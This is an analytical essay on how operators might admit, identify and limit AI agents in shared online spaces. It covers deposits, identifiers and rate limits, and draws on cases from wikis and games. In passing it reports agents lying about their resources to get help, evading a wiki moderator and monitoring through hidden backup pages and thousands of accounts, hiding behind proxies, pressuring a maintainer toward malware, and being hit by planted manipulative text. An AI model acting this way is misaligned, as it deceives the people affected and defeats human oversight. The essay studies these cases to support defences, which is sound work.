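The Claude town, which had no crimes, also had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent told another that it had no credits and would shut down without help, while the ledger showed that it had credits to spend. The mixed town had seven such cases, the Grok town four and the Gemini town three. A lie sent to five agents counted as five, so the Claude town's total comes from only a handful of episodes. In 11 further cases, Claude agents organised the spread of false claims as declared experiments. They had earlier passed a law requiring public claims to be testable, which was intended to keep claims honest, but the researchers think it rewarded these experiments.

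The ledger recorded every balance, so the researchers could prove that agents lied about theirs when begging. Their AI classifier was much less reliable without the ledger. It flagged 16 statements in the Gemini town as deception, but only five were deceptive. Some of the others were truthful complaints about theft. An operator that bans "deception" in general will face the same difficulty, but it can enforce a ban on misstating one's balance by checking the log.

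The bans were also less clear than the three channels suggest. None of the published constitution's five articles forbids theft, violence, arson, deception or hoarding, and the rest of the published wording doesn't ban lying or hoarding either. The agents' instructions call violence criminal, but they also list punching as a way to restore influence, which agents need to keep up. The arson tool's description calls arson "an extreme criminal act" and then reserves it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which an agent could easily read as permission. The intelligence specialist's role includes the instruction "Take what you can". The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models handle contradictory instructions than of how they treat a clear ban.

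Its most useful finding for operators is that the same model behaved differently depending on which agents it was with. The Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they were among themselves, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. The Claude agents committed no violations among themselves and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. One agent, Kade, committed all three. A Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, and Kade responded by threatening Flora and stealing from it twice. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Three acts of retaliation by one agent are weak evidence for that, and the improvement among the Grok agents was a far larger change.

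With only two or three agents per model in the mixed town, one unusual agent can skew a model's results. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown, while the third Gemini agent committed three. The company ran each set-up several times and published figures from one representative run per town. It reports that the general pattern was the same across runs, but the numbers differed. All four models were cheaper versions chosen to save money, and their makers have since replaced them. The results don't show which current model behaves best, but they are a good reason to test agents in the mixture that an operator expects to host.

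### A custom without a rule

Agents in SpaceMolt rescue one another, though no rule requires it. A ship that runs out of fuel far from a station is stuck. An explorer named Lyra Voss has been stranded at least four times, and other players came to help each time. One faction, End of Line, numbers its rescue requests and has reached the 1,500s, and one of its members made more than 50 automated deliveries in a day.

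SpaceMolt's developers had encouraged the custom. They first built a system that let stranded players pay for a rescue mission, and provided fuel pumps and tankers for the job. Agents flew out, realised they had no pump, threw some fuel cells overboard and left without collecting the reward. The developers then dropped the payment and made each distress call add a mission for any player within a few jumps, which worked better. They attributed the agents' willingness to help to the models' training as helpful assistants, but they had not planned the rescue factions or the coordination on the forum.

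The developers also report that the first players established the game's customs and later arrivals adopted them. Since many of the agents forget everything between sessions, the custom of helping presumably survives in forum posts, faction instructions and the distress calls themselves. An operator that wants agents to help each other could therefore start by making it easy to see who needs help and to give it. This might not work with agents built on models that are less inclined to help.

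A custom of answering every call is also easy to exploit. The rescuers resent the pirates' fake distress calls but, according to the developers, still fall for them every time. A person would probably become suspicious after the second ambush, but an agent that has forgotten both ambushes needs someone to put a warning where it will read it before setting off.

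## Setting the terms on which agents and people share a space

SpaceMolt can apply one set of rules to everyone because all its players are agents. Most shared environments also include people, and their operators must decide whether to admit agents. Operators can ban agents, approve them individually, label them, give them a separate area, or treat them like people. An operator that never considers the question treats agents like people by default, as a small German wiki did in 2026.

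### Eighteen thousand posts on a quiet wiki

In late May 2026, OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, to swap answers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

On June 2, the wiki's moderator noticed what looked like spam. Two weeks later the agents were making thousands of edits a week. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator deleted pages by hand every evening, at one point about 100 a day. The agents worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reports that on June 19 one agent pointed the others to a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". The agents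 used 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), so banning accounts one by one would have achieved very little.

The activity died out on June 22, but probably not because of the moderator. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports visits from OpenAI's network addresses on June 21 and 22, and the researchers who later uncovered the incident think OpenAI's employees found the agents and shut them down. The moderator spent tens of hours deleting pages over six weeks, so the clean-up seems to have continued for about three weeks after the agents stopped.

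In late August, researchers including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale found the posts while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. Counts of the posts range from 15,000 to 18,000. The public heard nothing until September 4, though two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

OpenAI responded the next day with a statement, printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It called the "wiki incident" a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and considered it similar to incidents it had already disclosed. The company also said that the field had no clear standard for reporting such events, and promised a framework. It did not say when it had found out about the incident (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used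 a German wiki website*). The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. EU law gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the worst, but no US law required a report.

Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, said the company had not contacted him. He told Satter and Seetharaman (*OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*) that responsibility lay with "the people and organizations behind" the machine. By then investigators had found similar messages on more than ten other sites. One was a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high-school teacher set up in 2008, the kind of site that rarely has anyone on duty to notice them.

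### Why people object to agents that break no rule

The agents on DseWiki were getting round their developer's restrictions, but people also object to automated participants that behave well. Suppose a game has one good ore field, shared by a person who plays for two hours every evening and an agent that mines around the clock. The agent has twelve times as long to mine, so the player logs in to find the ore gone even though the agent has broken no rule.

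Reading a public web page is equally innocent. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, said that agents it believes OpenAI operated had made millions of automated requests to its sites. This traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of one service in May, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*. The agents had also broken the rules by making unapproved edits and trying to misuse a note-taking tool. But the attempts on the tool failed, and Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the edits were not on pages that general readers see. The ordinary reading may well have done more damage than these violations, and a rule about individual acts would not have covered it.

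Agents also use up people's attention. An agent that posts a polite, relevant comment every minute posts 1,440 a day, more than anyone can read, let alone answer.

### Banning agents

Most commercial online games forbid bots. The rule is hard to enforce because the operator has to infer automation from behaviour, and will sometimes ban a human who plays in a fast, monotonous way. The rule also removes any automation that people found useful.

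Wikipedia adopted a ban on text generated by language models on March 20, 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026). Two agents that editors dealt with that month illustrate the weakness of bans. The first, TomWikiAssist, announced that it was an agent, and administrators blocked it. It was already blogging about the block on March 12, before the ban, so the block presumably rested on an older rule against unapproved bots. The second, HermeneuticMind, ignored warnings and hid behind residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from a home. Editors caught it too, but The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* raises the question of what happens when an agent does not disclose what it is. If agents lose their accounts for disclosing this, deployers will learn to hide it.

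A ban on agents would probably not have saved DseWiki either, because agents that got around their own developer's restrictions were unlikely to obey the wiki's rules. A ban still makes sense where an activity is meant to depend on human effort, as in a chess tournament, or where the operator has nobody to supervise agents, but the operator should expect it to deter mainly deployers who read the rules.

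### Admitting agents by approval

Wikipedia has long allowed conventional bots under certain conditions. The May 2024 version of its bot policy requires a deployer (the policy says "operator") to get approval for each task. The deployer should be an experienced editor in good standing and must describe precisely what the bot will do. After other editors comment, a member of the Bot Approvals Group, technically skilled volunteers approved by the community, usually allows a short trial, during which the deployer watches the bot, reviews its edits and repairs its mistakes. If the bot works and there is consensus that the task is worth doing, the group approves the task.

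The bot gets its own account, usually with "Bot" at the end of the name, and a page that identifies the deployer. By custom it makes no more than 20 edits a minute unless the group has explicitly allowed more. Deployers should answer questions about the bot themselves, not through its account. Any administrator may block an unapproved bot on sight, and a bot that does anything outside its approved task can also lose its account. Some deployers provide a page where other editors can switch the bot off without having to block it. One editor, Headbomb, compares running a bot without approval to driving without a licence, which gets people into trouble even if they drive well, and adds that having a licence doesn't allow anyone to run people over.

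All of this takes volunteers' time and makes honest deployers wait. The system also suits programs that do one predictable thing. Wikipedia bars most unsupervised edits that depend on context, even spelling corrections, because a bot will sometimes change a word that was right. Almost everything an AI agent might usefully do on a wiki depends on context. A trial is also weaker evidence about an agent than about a simple bot, because the deployer can switch to another model the next day and because an agent's behavior can depend on which other agents are present. In Emergence AI's simulated towns, Grok agents broke far fewer rules when they shared a town with other models' agents than when they were among themselves.

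Rate limits need adjusting for each site. At Wikipedia's customary limit of 20 edits a minute, the 18,000 posts on DseWiki would have taken only 15 hours, so the limit would hardly have protected the site's moderator. Approval only restrains deployers who apply for it, and the agents that edited Wikimedia's sites never went through the process.

### Giving agents their own area

Nobody can complain that agents took all the ore if people do not mine there. SpaceMolt and Moltbook are both meant for agents alone.

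Moltbook has had the opposite problem: PC Gamer noted that people could pose as agents. Many websites screen out programs with puzzles that are supposed to be easy only for people. A site for agents could instead set a task that people are too slow to do by hand, but a person could have a program do the task and then write the post, so impostors are hard to keep out or count.

People posing as agents on Moltbook mostly mislead spectators and researchers. They would be more dangerous in a space where agents act on one another's suggestions, since one person could give thousands of agents an instruction disguised as advice from a peer. In the DeepMind experiment, several agents started to cheat after watching others get away with it.

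A separate area might still make agents less likely to use other people's sites to communicate. Clark draws this lesson from the DeepMind study, because agents without a shared channel tend to improvise one from whatever they can reach. But a separate area might not have kept OpenAI's agents off DseWiki, because they were sharing test answers and ways to avoid monitoring, which gave them good reason to stay away from a board their developer could read.

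### Treating agents like people

If the same rules apply to everyone, the operator does not have to work out who is a machine. Wikipedia partly follows this approach, since people who edit by hand at a bot's pace may be subject to its bot rules.

Open-source software projects often come close to treating agents and people equally. Outsiders can propose changes, and a maintainer, often a volunteer, decides which to accept. On August 4, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pressured a maintainer during a test of its hacking skills. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes this as an attempt to get malware into a real project, where it could have spread to other software built on that code. Copies of Mythos 5 in separate test runs also coordinated through public code repositories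 and used accounts that other agents had created on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

A maintainer who treats contributors as people tends to assume that each account belongs to one contributor with a continuous history. That assumption fails when agents take over one another's accounts. The maintainer also has limited free time to reject contributions.

Some rules make little sense without a person behind the account. *The Interrogation* (2026), a post on the blog of the agent TomWikiAssist, argues that Wikipedia's policies "assume a person" who can discuss edits and appeal a block. The agent had volunteered its deployer's full name. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing editors' identities, but The Wikipedian points out that it was unclear whether any human was responsible for the disclosure or whether the name was correct.

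People do not necessarily treat an agent as an equal either. According to the blog, someone planted text on a discussion page to manipulate the agent's responses, which would have been pointless against a human editor.

### Labels or equal treatment

The argument for labeling agents is that people can then decide how much time and trust to give them. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode received a press inquiry from a reporter named Michael Chen. He learned that Chen was a bot only because the email looked slightly odd and he had someone check it. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* reports that the site had published nearly 100 articles, with real quotes gathered by fake writers. With a label, Calvin would have known that Chen was a bot without having to check. Wikimedia also wants agents to be easy to identify, so that site owners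 can choose how to deal with them.

Supporters of equal treatment can answer that a bad edit is bad whoever makes it, that dishonest deployers will leave the label off, and that honest ones will suffer for using it. TomWikiAssist's case supports the last point. A yes-or-no label also fits some accounts poorly, such as those in Brocktree's partly scripted SpaceMolt swarm.

These are good reasons not to rely on labels alone, but labels are still useful. An operator can reward honest labelling and punish concealment more severely than an ordinary mistake. Wikipedia, for example, rewards deployers of approved bots by relaxing some technical limits and leaving the bots' edits out of the default list of recent changes. Treating agents and people equally, by contrast, offers no good way to handle volume. Rules that work at a human pace can fail badly when one deployer has hundreds of accounts, and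 a moderator may have worked a month of evenings dealing with an agent before the operator can judge it by its conduct.

The sensible arrangement therefore seems to be the one Wikipedia uses for conventional bots, in which the ordinary rules apply to everyone and automated accounts have extra duties. An agent's identification has to include a way to contact someone. About half the accounts on DseWiki had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone could have chosen that name, and it didn't tell the moderator whom to contact. Proving who is responsible for an agent is a separate problem.

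### An admission checklist

An operator could ask these questions before letting an agent in:

1. Would the place still serve its purpose if most of the activity came from agents? If not, ban them, cap their share or give them a separate area.
2. Which person will answer messages about this agent, and how quickly? An agent with no human contact stays out.
3. What exactly will it do, and which model does it run on? A new task or a new model needs a fresh application.
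4. How much can the moderators check? If they can review 100 pages a day, all the agents together should produce fewer than that.
5. Has it passed a trial? Start in a test area, then move to the live environment with someone reviewing every action and other agents present.
6. Will people see the label where they meet the agent? A note on a profile page does not help someone who receives an email.
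7. Can a moderator stop it without the deployer's help, and has anyone tried?
8. Who will repair the damage if it goes wrong? Wikipedia gives this job to the deployer.
9. When does the approval lapse? Wikipedia withdraws it if the bot and its deployer have both been inactive for two years, but an agent whose model changes every few months needs a much earlier review.
10. What happens to agents that never applied? Let any moderator pause one immediately, and work out who sent it afterwards.

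## Tying accounts to someone answerable

Banning a harmful agent achieves little if its deployer can open another account a minute later. Returning under a new identity to escape a bad record is called whitewashing, and it was easy on LambdaMOO. A few days after a wizard deleted Mr. Bungle, a newcomer called Dr. Jest appeared and began stuffing other characters into a jar that held a tiny Mr. Bungle. According to Dibbell's article in The Village Voice, the same man was behind both characters. He had presumably just got a new Internet account, so LambdaMOO's registration program did not recognize him. A petition to delete him again quickly gathered 52 signatures but stalled before reaching a ballot.

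Dr. Jest was much less unpleasant than Mr. Bungle, and Dibbell thought the man behind both characters had taken the punishment to heart. The man soon stopped logging in as Dr. Jest, perhaps to start a third character. So the disgrace may have changed his behavior even though the ban didn't keep him out. With an agent, any such effect would depend on the deployer.

### What a ban has to cost

A ban deters an offence only if the expected loss is greater than the gain. Someone who loses an account can either replace it or do without it, and will choose whichever is cheaper. The condition is therefore:

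**chance of detection × the smaller of (value of the account, cost of replacing it) > gain from the offence**

Suppose an offender gains 5 credits from an offence, the operator catches and bans half of offenders, and a new account costs 1 credit. The expected loss is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 credits, a tenth of the gain, so the ban doesn't deter offenders. Even perfect detection would raise the loss only to 1. Now suppose each account requires a deposit of 20 credits, which the operator keeps if it bans the account. The deposit alone makes the expected loss 0.5 × 20 = 10, twice the gain, so the ban becomes a deterrent. But if the operator catches only one offender in ten, the deposit has to exceed 50 credits to outweigh the gain on its own.

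Bans are weakest against the people operators most want to keep out, because those people have little to rebuild when they replace an account. A trader with a full warehouse and regular customers may need months to recover from a ban, but a griefer who only wants to block a doorway can do it just as well with a new character.

An agent can open a SpaceMolt account with a single command. SpaceMolt's *Accounts & Registration* calls running several accounts "completely normal" and sets no cap. The server allows each IP address 30 sign-up and log-in attempts a minute, which is enough for hundreds of new accounts an hour.

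### Second Life drops its entry check

Linden Lab, the company behind Second Life, used to charge a one-time fee of $9.95 for a basic account. In July 2005 it waived the fee for a week but still asked for a credit card or PayPal account, and completed registrations rose by 350%, according to MarketingSherpa's *Give Away Free Basic Memberships, Send Paid Subscriptions Skyrocketing* (2006). Linden Lab made basic accounts free that September. On their blog, Habitat Chronicles (2005), designers of Habitat congratulated the company and warned of the new abusers who come when registration has no barrier.

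In January 2006, Linden Lab tried removing the card request too, for 48 hours. The company's head of marketing considered the test a failure because the people who joined did not spend money. In June the company dropped the requirement anyway.

Residents objected at once. In *The other side of removing age verification*, a forum discussion started by Einsman Schlegel (2006), a resident called Io Zeno wrote that unlimited alternate accounts made banning anyone "a joke". Another replied that a card had never proved much, since anyone with cash could buy a prepaid one. The Escapist wrote that an attacker whom Linden Lab had reportedly banned for good could get back in with a borrowed card and a new internet address.

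Linden Lab spent the following months adding substitutes. Within weeks, it restored the payment requirement for the separate teenagers' area. From June 28, each profile showed whether the resident had given payment details (Linden Lab, *Release Notes for Second Life 1.10.5(1)*, 2006). By late August, landowners could bar accounts without them, and Angel Fluffy tested this by walking an alternate account into the barrier (*error message on "deny no payment info on file"*, 2006). In April 2007, Niles Nemeth reported being refused a second alternate account (*Limit on Alts?*, 2007).

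The company also recorded a profile of each user's computer. When it permanently banned an account, it could ban others used on the same machine and block new ones. In *Hardware ID's and banished accounts*, a discussion begun by Ceera Murakami (2006), an employee named Robin Linden acknowledged that relatives and roommates had lost their accounts by mistake. The method would suit agents even less, because many of them run on rented servers. A ban on the machine could hit an unrelated customer, and the offender could rent another server.

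People disagreed in 2006 about how much harm open registration was doing. That June, a Linden Lab employee wrote that the "abuse levees" were holding. In *Something quick about rising griefing* (2006), Michi Lumin answered that the company might be coping with the reports, but residents were not coping with the griefers. Both could have been right. Engadget's *The Virtual Whirl* (2010) later reported that large groups of troublemakers arrived that May and June but caused only small-scale nuisance, except to a few well-known residents, whom they griefed routinely.

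Second Life's worst attacks came before it introduced free accounts. Engadget's *Linden Lab versus the griefers* (2009) reports that a small group could at that time disrupt the service for thousands or tens of thousands of people. A fee and a card check had not prevented this. So although Second Life is good evidence that free accounts weaken bans, it is poor evidence that they cause disruption on that scale.

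### Why cheap names make newcomers suspect

Jopsy Pendragon, a resident, argued in the discussion Schlegel started that landowners who could no longer list the people to keep out would have to list the people to let in. Another resident, Eloise Pasteur, complained in *Questions for Philip and Robin part 2* (2006) that the company's hurried repairs were creating "a caste system".

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) had already explained why, using a model of a large community whose members meet at random in pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can look up what a name has done before, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an old member with a new name.

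Cooperation is easy to sustain when members have permanent names. They can refuse to cooperate for one round with anyone who has just cheated, which removes the incentive to cheat. This punishment fails if members can easily take new names, because a cheater can return as a newcomer.

The community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats. In theory this would deter everyone, but one malicious member or one accidental mistake would end all cooperation. The remaining option is to make newcomers earn good treatment. Established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it because they'll be treated well later. Anyone who starts again under a new name has to go through this period again.

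These dues also fall on honest newcomers. If a share α of the members leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the best achievable average gain is about 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 under permanent names. At a turnover of 10% the community loses about 5% of the possible benefit, and at 20% about 11%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better when the community is large and mistakes are rare. The loss arises because names are easy to replace. If members were friendlier to newcomers to avoid it, cheating and returning under a new name would become profitable.

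Dues take many forms. A seller on eBay might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but send goods to a regular buyer immediately. Suspicion of newcomers can also hurt people who badly need a welcome. After someone posing as a 15-year-old girl deceived an online group for parents of premature babies, members began checking that newcomers really had premature babies, and the atmosphere put some newcomers off.

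In the model, each member is one player with one name at a time. But a deployer can have a hundred agents go through the dues period at once, and a month of bad treatment is no hardship for software. Dues that would discourage a person may therefore do little more than delay a patient deployer.

### One party posing as many

Even if nobody ever abandoned an account with a bad record, one party could still hold a hundred accounts. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur studied this problem in networks of computers that protect data by keeping copies on several machines. The protection depends on the machines having different owners. In a Sybil attack, one party presents many identities and ends up holding all the supposedly independent copies. The same trick works on votes, ratings and any other rule that counts accounts.

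Douceur shows that making each identity do some work, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit, is not enough to expose fake ones. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 1,000 times that participant's resources can pass as 1,000 participants. The network must also test everybody at once, or the attacker will solve the puzzles one after another and collect an identity for each.

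Vouching by existing members doesn't solve the problem either. If three members must vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur concludes that in a large network, only a central authority can reliably ensure that each party has only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* agrees that certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but notes that Douceur does not explain how the authority would check that a party has only one identity.

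A virtual world is in a better position than Douceur's networks because its operator is a central authority. But the operator knows only what people tell it. Linden Lab published figures showing 3.1 million registrations by about 1.9 million people. In *Second Life hard numbers*, the game designer Koster first attributed the difference to alternate accounts. He suspected there were even more, because the company matched accounts by payment details and email addresses, and people can have several of each. Linden Lab's Cory Ondrejka then told him that the difference also included people who had never managed to log in, who outnumbered the alternate accounts.

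### The Kurarin fleet

In early 2026, one deployer in the game SpaceMolt ran more than 100 automated accounts, known as the Kurarin fleet. The accounts mined and traded across all five empires for days, then dozens destroyed themselves in coordinated waves at Nexus Prime. The game's police shot one down, which the developers call the first law enforcement action against a bot swarm.

The deployer used self-destruction to collect equipment, because a player whose ship was destroyed came back to life with free ship modules. After SpaceMolt's developers patched the exploit, the deployer had some of the accounts kill others to earn combat experience, which the developers called "resourceful."

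The second trick is a small Sybil attack. Awarding experience for winning a fight makes sense if the loser was trying to survive, and the game treated the two accounts as rivals. SpaceMolt permits both combat and multiple accounts, so it isn't clear that the deployer broke any rule. The first trick was more clearly a violation, because the terms forbid exploiting bugs instead of reporting them. The developers report a patch but no penalty.

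The fleet's faction was a nuisance, but it was also one of four that together repaired a failing space station, supplying circuit boards, purified water and other goods. By mid-April the deployer had left the game. According to SpaceMolt, the number of recorded events fell by 56% overnight, and new factions took the fleet's place. Banning the whole fleet would have caused much the same fall. An operator that depends on high activity figures might hesitate to ban a large deployer, and the deployer would know this.

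SpaceMolt now requires a registration code that links each new account to an account on the game's website, so its developers could withhold experience when two accounts under the same website account fight each other. But accounts created before the code existed may still be unlinked, and nothing obvious stops a deployer from opening a second website account. According to SpaceMolt's *Privacy Policy*, the game collects an email address but no name, phone number or payment details, and deletes its records of IP addresses within seven days. A deployer who waits a week and uses a new email address would be hard to recognise.

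### What each barrier costs

An operator can make accounts harder to replace in several ways, but honest newcomers face the same barriers.

| Barrier | How a banned deployer gets back in | Cost to honest newcomers | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Pays another one | Money tied up, and lost after a mistaken ban | Low, if the payment can be anonymous |
| Phone check | Gets another number | Small for most, but shuts out anyone without an accepted number | The number usually leads to a person |
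| Waiting period | Opens spare accounts in advance | Everyone waits | None |
| Verified deployer | Uses someone else's identity | Paperwork, and exclusion where checks don't work | High |

Deposits fit best because the operator can set the amount to match what a deployer could gain from abuse. Friedman and Resnick point out that somebody has to decide who forfeits a deposit, whereas a plain entry fee needs no judge. A fee or deposit large enough to worry a large firm could also keep out every student with one agent. The operator could start with a small amount and raise it as the deployer adds accounts or requests powers such as deleting other people's work.

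Waiting periods fully protect privacy, but they work poorly against AI agents. A deployer can open 50 accounts and wait until they are old enough to use, so the delay mainly hinders deployers who didn't plan ahead. Meanwhile, a person who wants to join a discussion today may never come back if they have to wait.

Even a free, quick registration form can deter good contributions. Hill and Shaw's *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* examines 136 wikis that began to require accounts. Bad contributions fell, but good ones fell much more. Some of the lost work would have come from members who already had accounts, apparently because contributions from people without accounts had prompted them to edit. A form won't annoy an agent, so a wiki could require registration only from agents and keep casual editing open to people, provided it can tell them apart.

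Verifying users' identities makes it hardest for them to replace an account, but it also creates the most dangerous records. Linden Lab's *Security Bulletin* (2006) reports that a September 2006 attack on the company's servers may have exposed the unencrypted names and addresses of all Second Life users. Engadget's *Linden Lab* (2008) lists other problems with the company's later system for checking ages and identities: doubts about the checking firm's respect for privacy, signs that people could easily cheat the system, and the possibility that some users outside the United States could not lawfully supply the information.

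Friedman and Resnick describe a way to verify people without telling the operator who they are. Each person gets one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for a given community. They explain the method with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with a real name.
2. A trusted intermediary checks the signature and confirms that this person has never had an identifier for this community.
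3. The intermediary signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet inside.
4. The applicant takes out the sheet and shows it to the community as proof.

Encryption does the same job online. The intermediary knows that the applicant has a pseudonym but not which one, although it could guess if a new name appeared right after it signed. For agents, the identifier should belong to the deployer and cover all of the deployer's accounts. A banned deployer could still borrow or buy an identifier from someone who has no use for it. And since nobody knows who is behind the pseudonym, nobody can bill that person for damage, so the operator might also want a deposit.

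### Whom to sanction

When an agent does harm, the operator can act against the running copy, the account, every agent of the same deployer, or the model. Stopping the running copy is the quickest way to end the damage, but it is almost useless as a punishment because the deployer can start another copy in seconds. If the agent recorded its method in its memory file, as the first cheat in the DeepMind experiment did, the new copy may continue using it.

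Acting against the account makes sense when the fault is confined to one agent and the account would be hard to replace. The agent may learn nothing from the ban, but its deployer has a reason to fix it.

When a deployer runs a large fleet, the operator has to apply penalties across all its accounts. A deployer might have 100 accounts, each of which gains 5 from an exploit and carries a deposit of 20, while the operator has only a 5% chance of catching any given account. If the operator takes only the deposits of the accounts it catches, the deployer gains 500 and loses 100 on average. But the operator has a better than 99% chance of catching at least one account, assuming the chances are independent, so taking all 100 deposits after one proven offence raises the expected loss to almost 2,000.

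The same multiplication puts honest deployers at risk. If the operator wrongly convicts one honest account in 1,000, and one conviction removes all of a deployer's accounts, an honest deployer with 100 accounts has nearly a 10% chance of losing them all. A single violation should therefore not be enough to remove a fleet. The operator could require evidence that the deployer ordered the conduct, profited from it across several accounts, or ignored a warning.

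Deployers will sometimes say they never told the agent to do what it did. Shapira and co-authors distinguish an agent's owner, who sets its instructions and permissions, from the provider, which trains the model. Both shape what the agent does, and the agents in their study could also rewrite their own instructions. But an operator usually has a relationship only with the deployer, who chose the model and can switch the agent off. That's a good reason to hold the deployer responsible for stopping and repairing the harm, even when it would be unfair to penalize them for causing it.

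Excluding a model is the least selective option. In the DeepMind experiment, it would have removed the 24 whistleblowers along with the 14 cheats. Even when a model's training is clearly at fault, restricting what its agents may do is a better first step.

### Identifiers for agents

To choose among these targets, the operator needs to know which copy acted, for whom, and on what model. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that others can look up. They compare this to aviation, where an investigator may need to trace one aircraft or every aircraft of the same type. The information could include whom to contact to shut the system down.

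An identifier is only useful if others can't copy it, and on DseWiki they could copy account names. A digital signature would be much harder to fake, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. But if an agent leaked its key, a stranger could act in its name. The operator would also need to trust whoever issued the identifier and checked the deployer.

Common standards may be some way off. The US standards body NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and Shapira and co-authors report that it prioritizes agents' identity, authorization and security. A shared format would spare deployers from proving who they are separately to every wiki and game. It could also make an agent easy to track across sites, unless the deployer had a different pseudonym for each, as Friedman and Resnick suggest.

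Moltbook uses a simpler rule of one agent per linked account. A deployer who wants a second agent needs a second account, so the rule works only as well as the other service prevents duplicate accounts. The site had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening, and nobody can tell from the rule alone how many people were behind them.

Friedman and Resnick expect communities that offer once-in-a-lifetime identifiers to distrust anyone who declines one. Operators can act on that distrust without turning away every unidentified agent. They could let unidentified agents read and make suggestions, but allow only agents with an answerable deployer to change or delete what others have made.

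## Building limits into the environment

An operator that lets unidentified agents read and make suggestions but not delete anything does not have to trust them to obey a rule against deleting. An agent that tries to delete a paragraph gets an error message, whether or not it has read the rules. A written rule works only if agents choose to follow it or someone enforces it.

Software can make an act impossible, make it less worthwhile, or confine it to one area. The fantasy world Ultima Online did all three in an April 2000 patch that split the world into two copies called Trammel and Felucca. *Publish 05 27th April* (2000) explains who could loot a monster that several players had fought. The server awarded points for damage and for hits, with a bonus for the first and last blows. Only the top scorer and players with at least 30% of the top score could take the loot.

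In Trammel, that passer-by could not take anything for the first two minutes. In Felucca they could, but the server marked them as a criminal, and anyone could then attack them. Trammel also shut out characters the server had marked as murderers, so they could keep killing only in Felucca.

When software makes an act impossible, nobody has to judge or punish it, but the software must be able to recognise the act. A server can measure how hard each player hit a monster, but it can't distinguish a helpful edit from a spiteful one. To prevent spiteful edits, the operator has to block something measurable, such as deleting recent text, which will also block some helpful edits.

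### What the software can check

Attacks are harder to judge than looting because the victim may have agreed to a fight. Simutronics, which ran text-based worlds, left the decision to its staff. Sanderson (2000), in *Online Justice Systems*, describes a typical dispute from his time there, in which one player insults another, who then attacks. Some of his colleagues thought the insult implied consent, while others wanted explicit consent, and whatever they decided left someone resentful.

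The makers of EverQuest, another fantasy world, gave each character a consent flag instead. Two characters could fight only if both had the flag on. This prevented fights without consent, but players could still harass each other in every other way. Sanderson predicted that people would create throwaway characters with the flag off, then follow others around, block entrances and attack monsters that someone else was already fighting. The victims would be unable to fight back, so they would have to call the staff.

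Raph Koster, Ultima Online's lead designer, had already seen players get around such flags in text worlds. In *A Philosophical Statement on Playerkilling*, he recalls that players healed the enemy someone was fighting, or casually dropped healing potions next to friends in a fight. Neither act was an attack, so the flag did not cover it.

Consent flags could work for agents that trade or edit together. Some tools in Emergence AI's simulated towns required another agent's prior consent. But the agents in *Agents of Chaos* sometimes obeyed people who were not their owners, and an agent that obeys strangers will probably also consent when they ask. The deployer should therefore be the one to consent to anything expensive.

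Permissions are simpler because the server only has to check whether an account has them. SpaceMolt's *Reference* describes factions with custom roles and a shared warehouse with a log of who took what. But an agent with permission to empty the warehouse can still do so by mistake, so it should have access only to the parts it needs.

Rate limits restrict how often an account may act. SpaceMolt allows each account one action every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day, but a deployer with 200 accounts can take more than 1.7 million. Drones raise the total further because each one follows its owner's script without using up the owner's turn. The limit also applies only to actions that change something, so an agent can apparently look up as much as it likes before deciding what to do.

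In May 2000, Ultima Online's developers tried a delay that grew with repeated use. Players had to wait at least two seconds between trips through a magical gate, and longer after each repeat. For some teleporters, the wait reached about 32 seconds before dropping back to two. An ordinary traveller would hardly notice, but someone hopping back and forth would spend most of the time waiting. An operator using such a delay for AI agents would have to count all of a deployer's accounts together, and should let the delay fall only after a quiet period.

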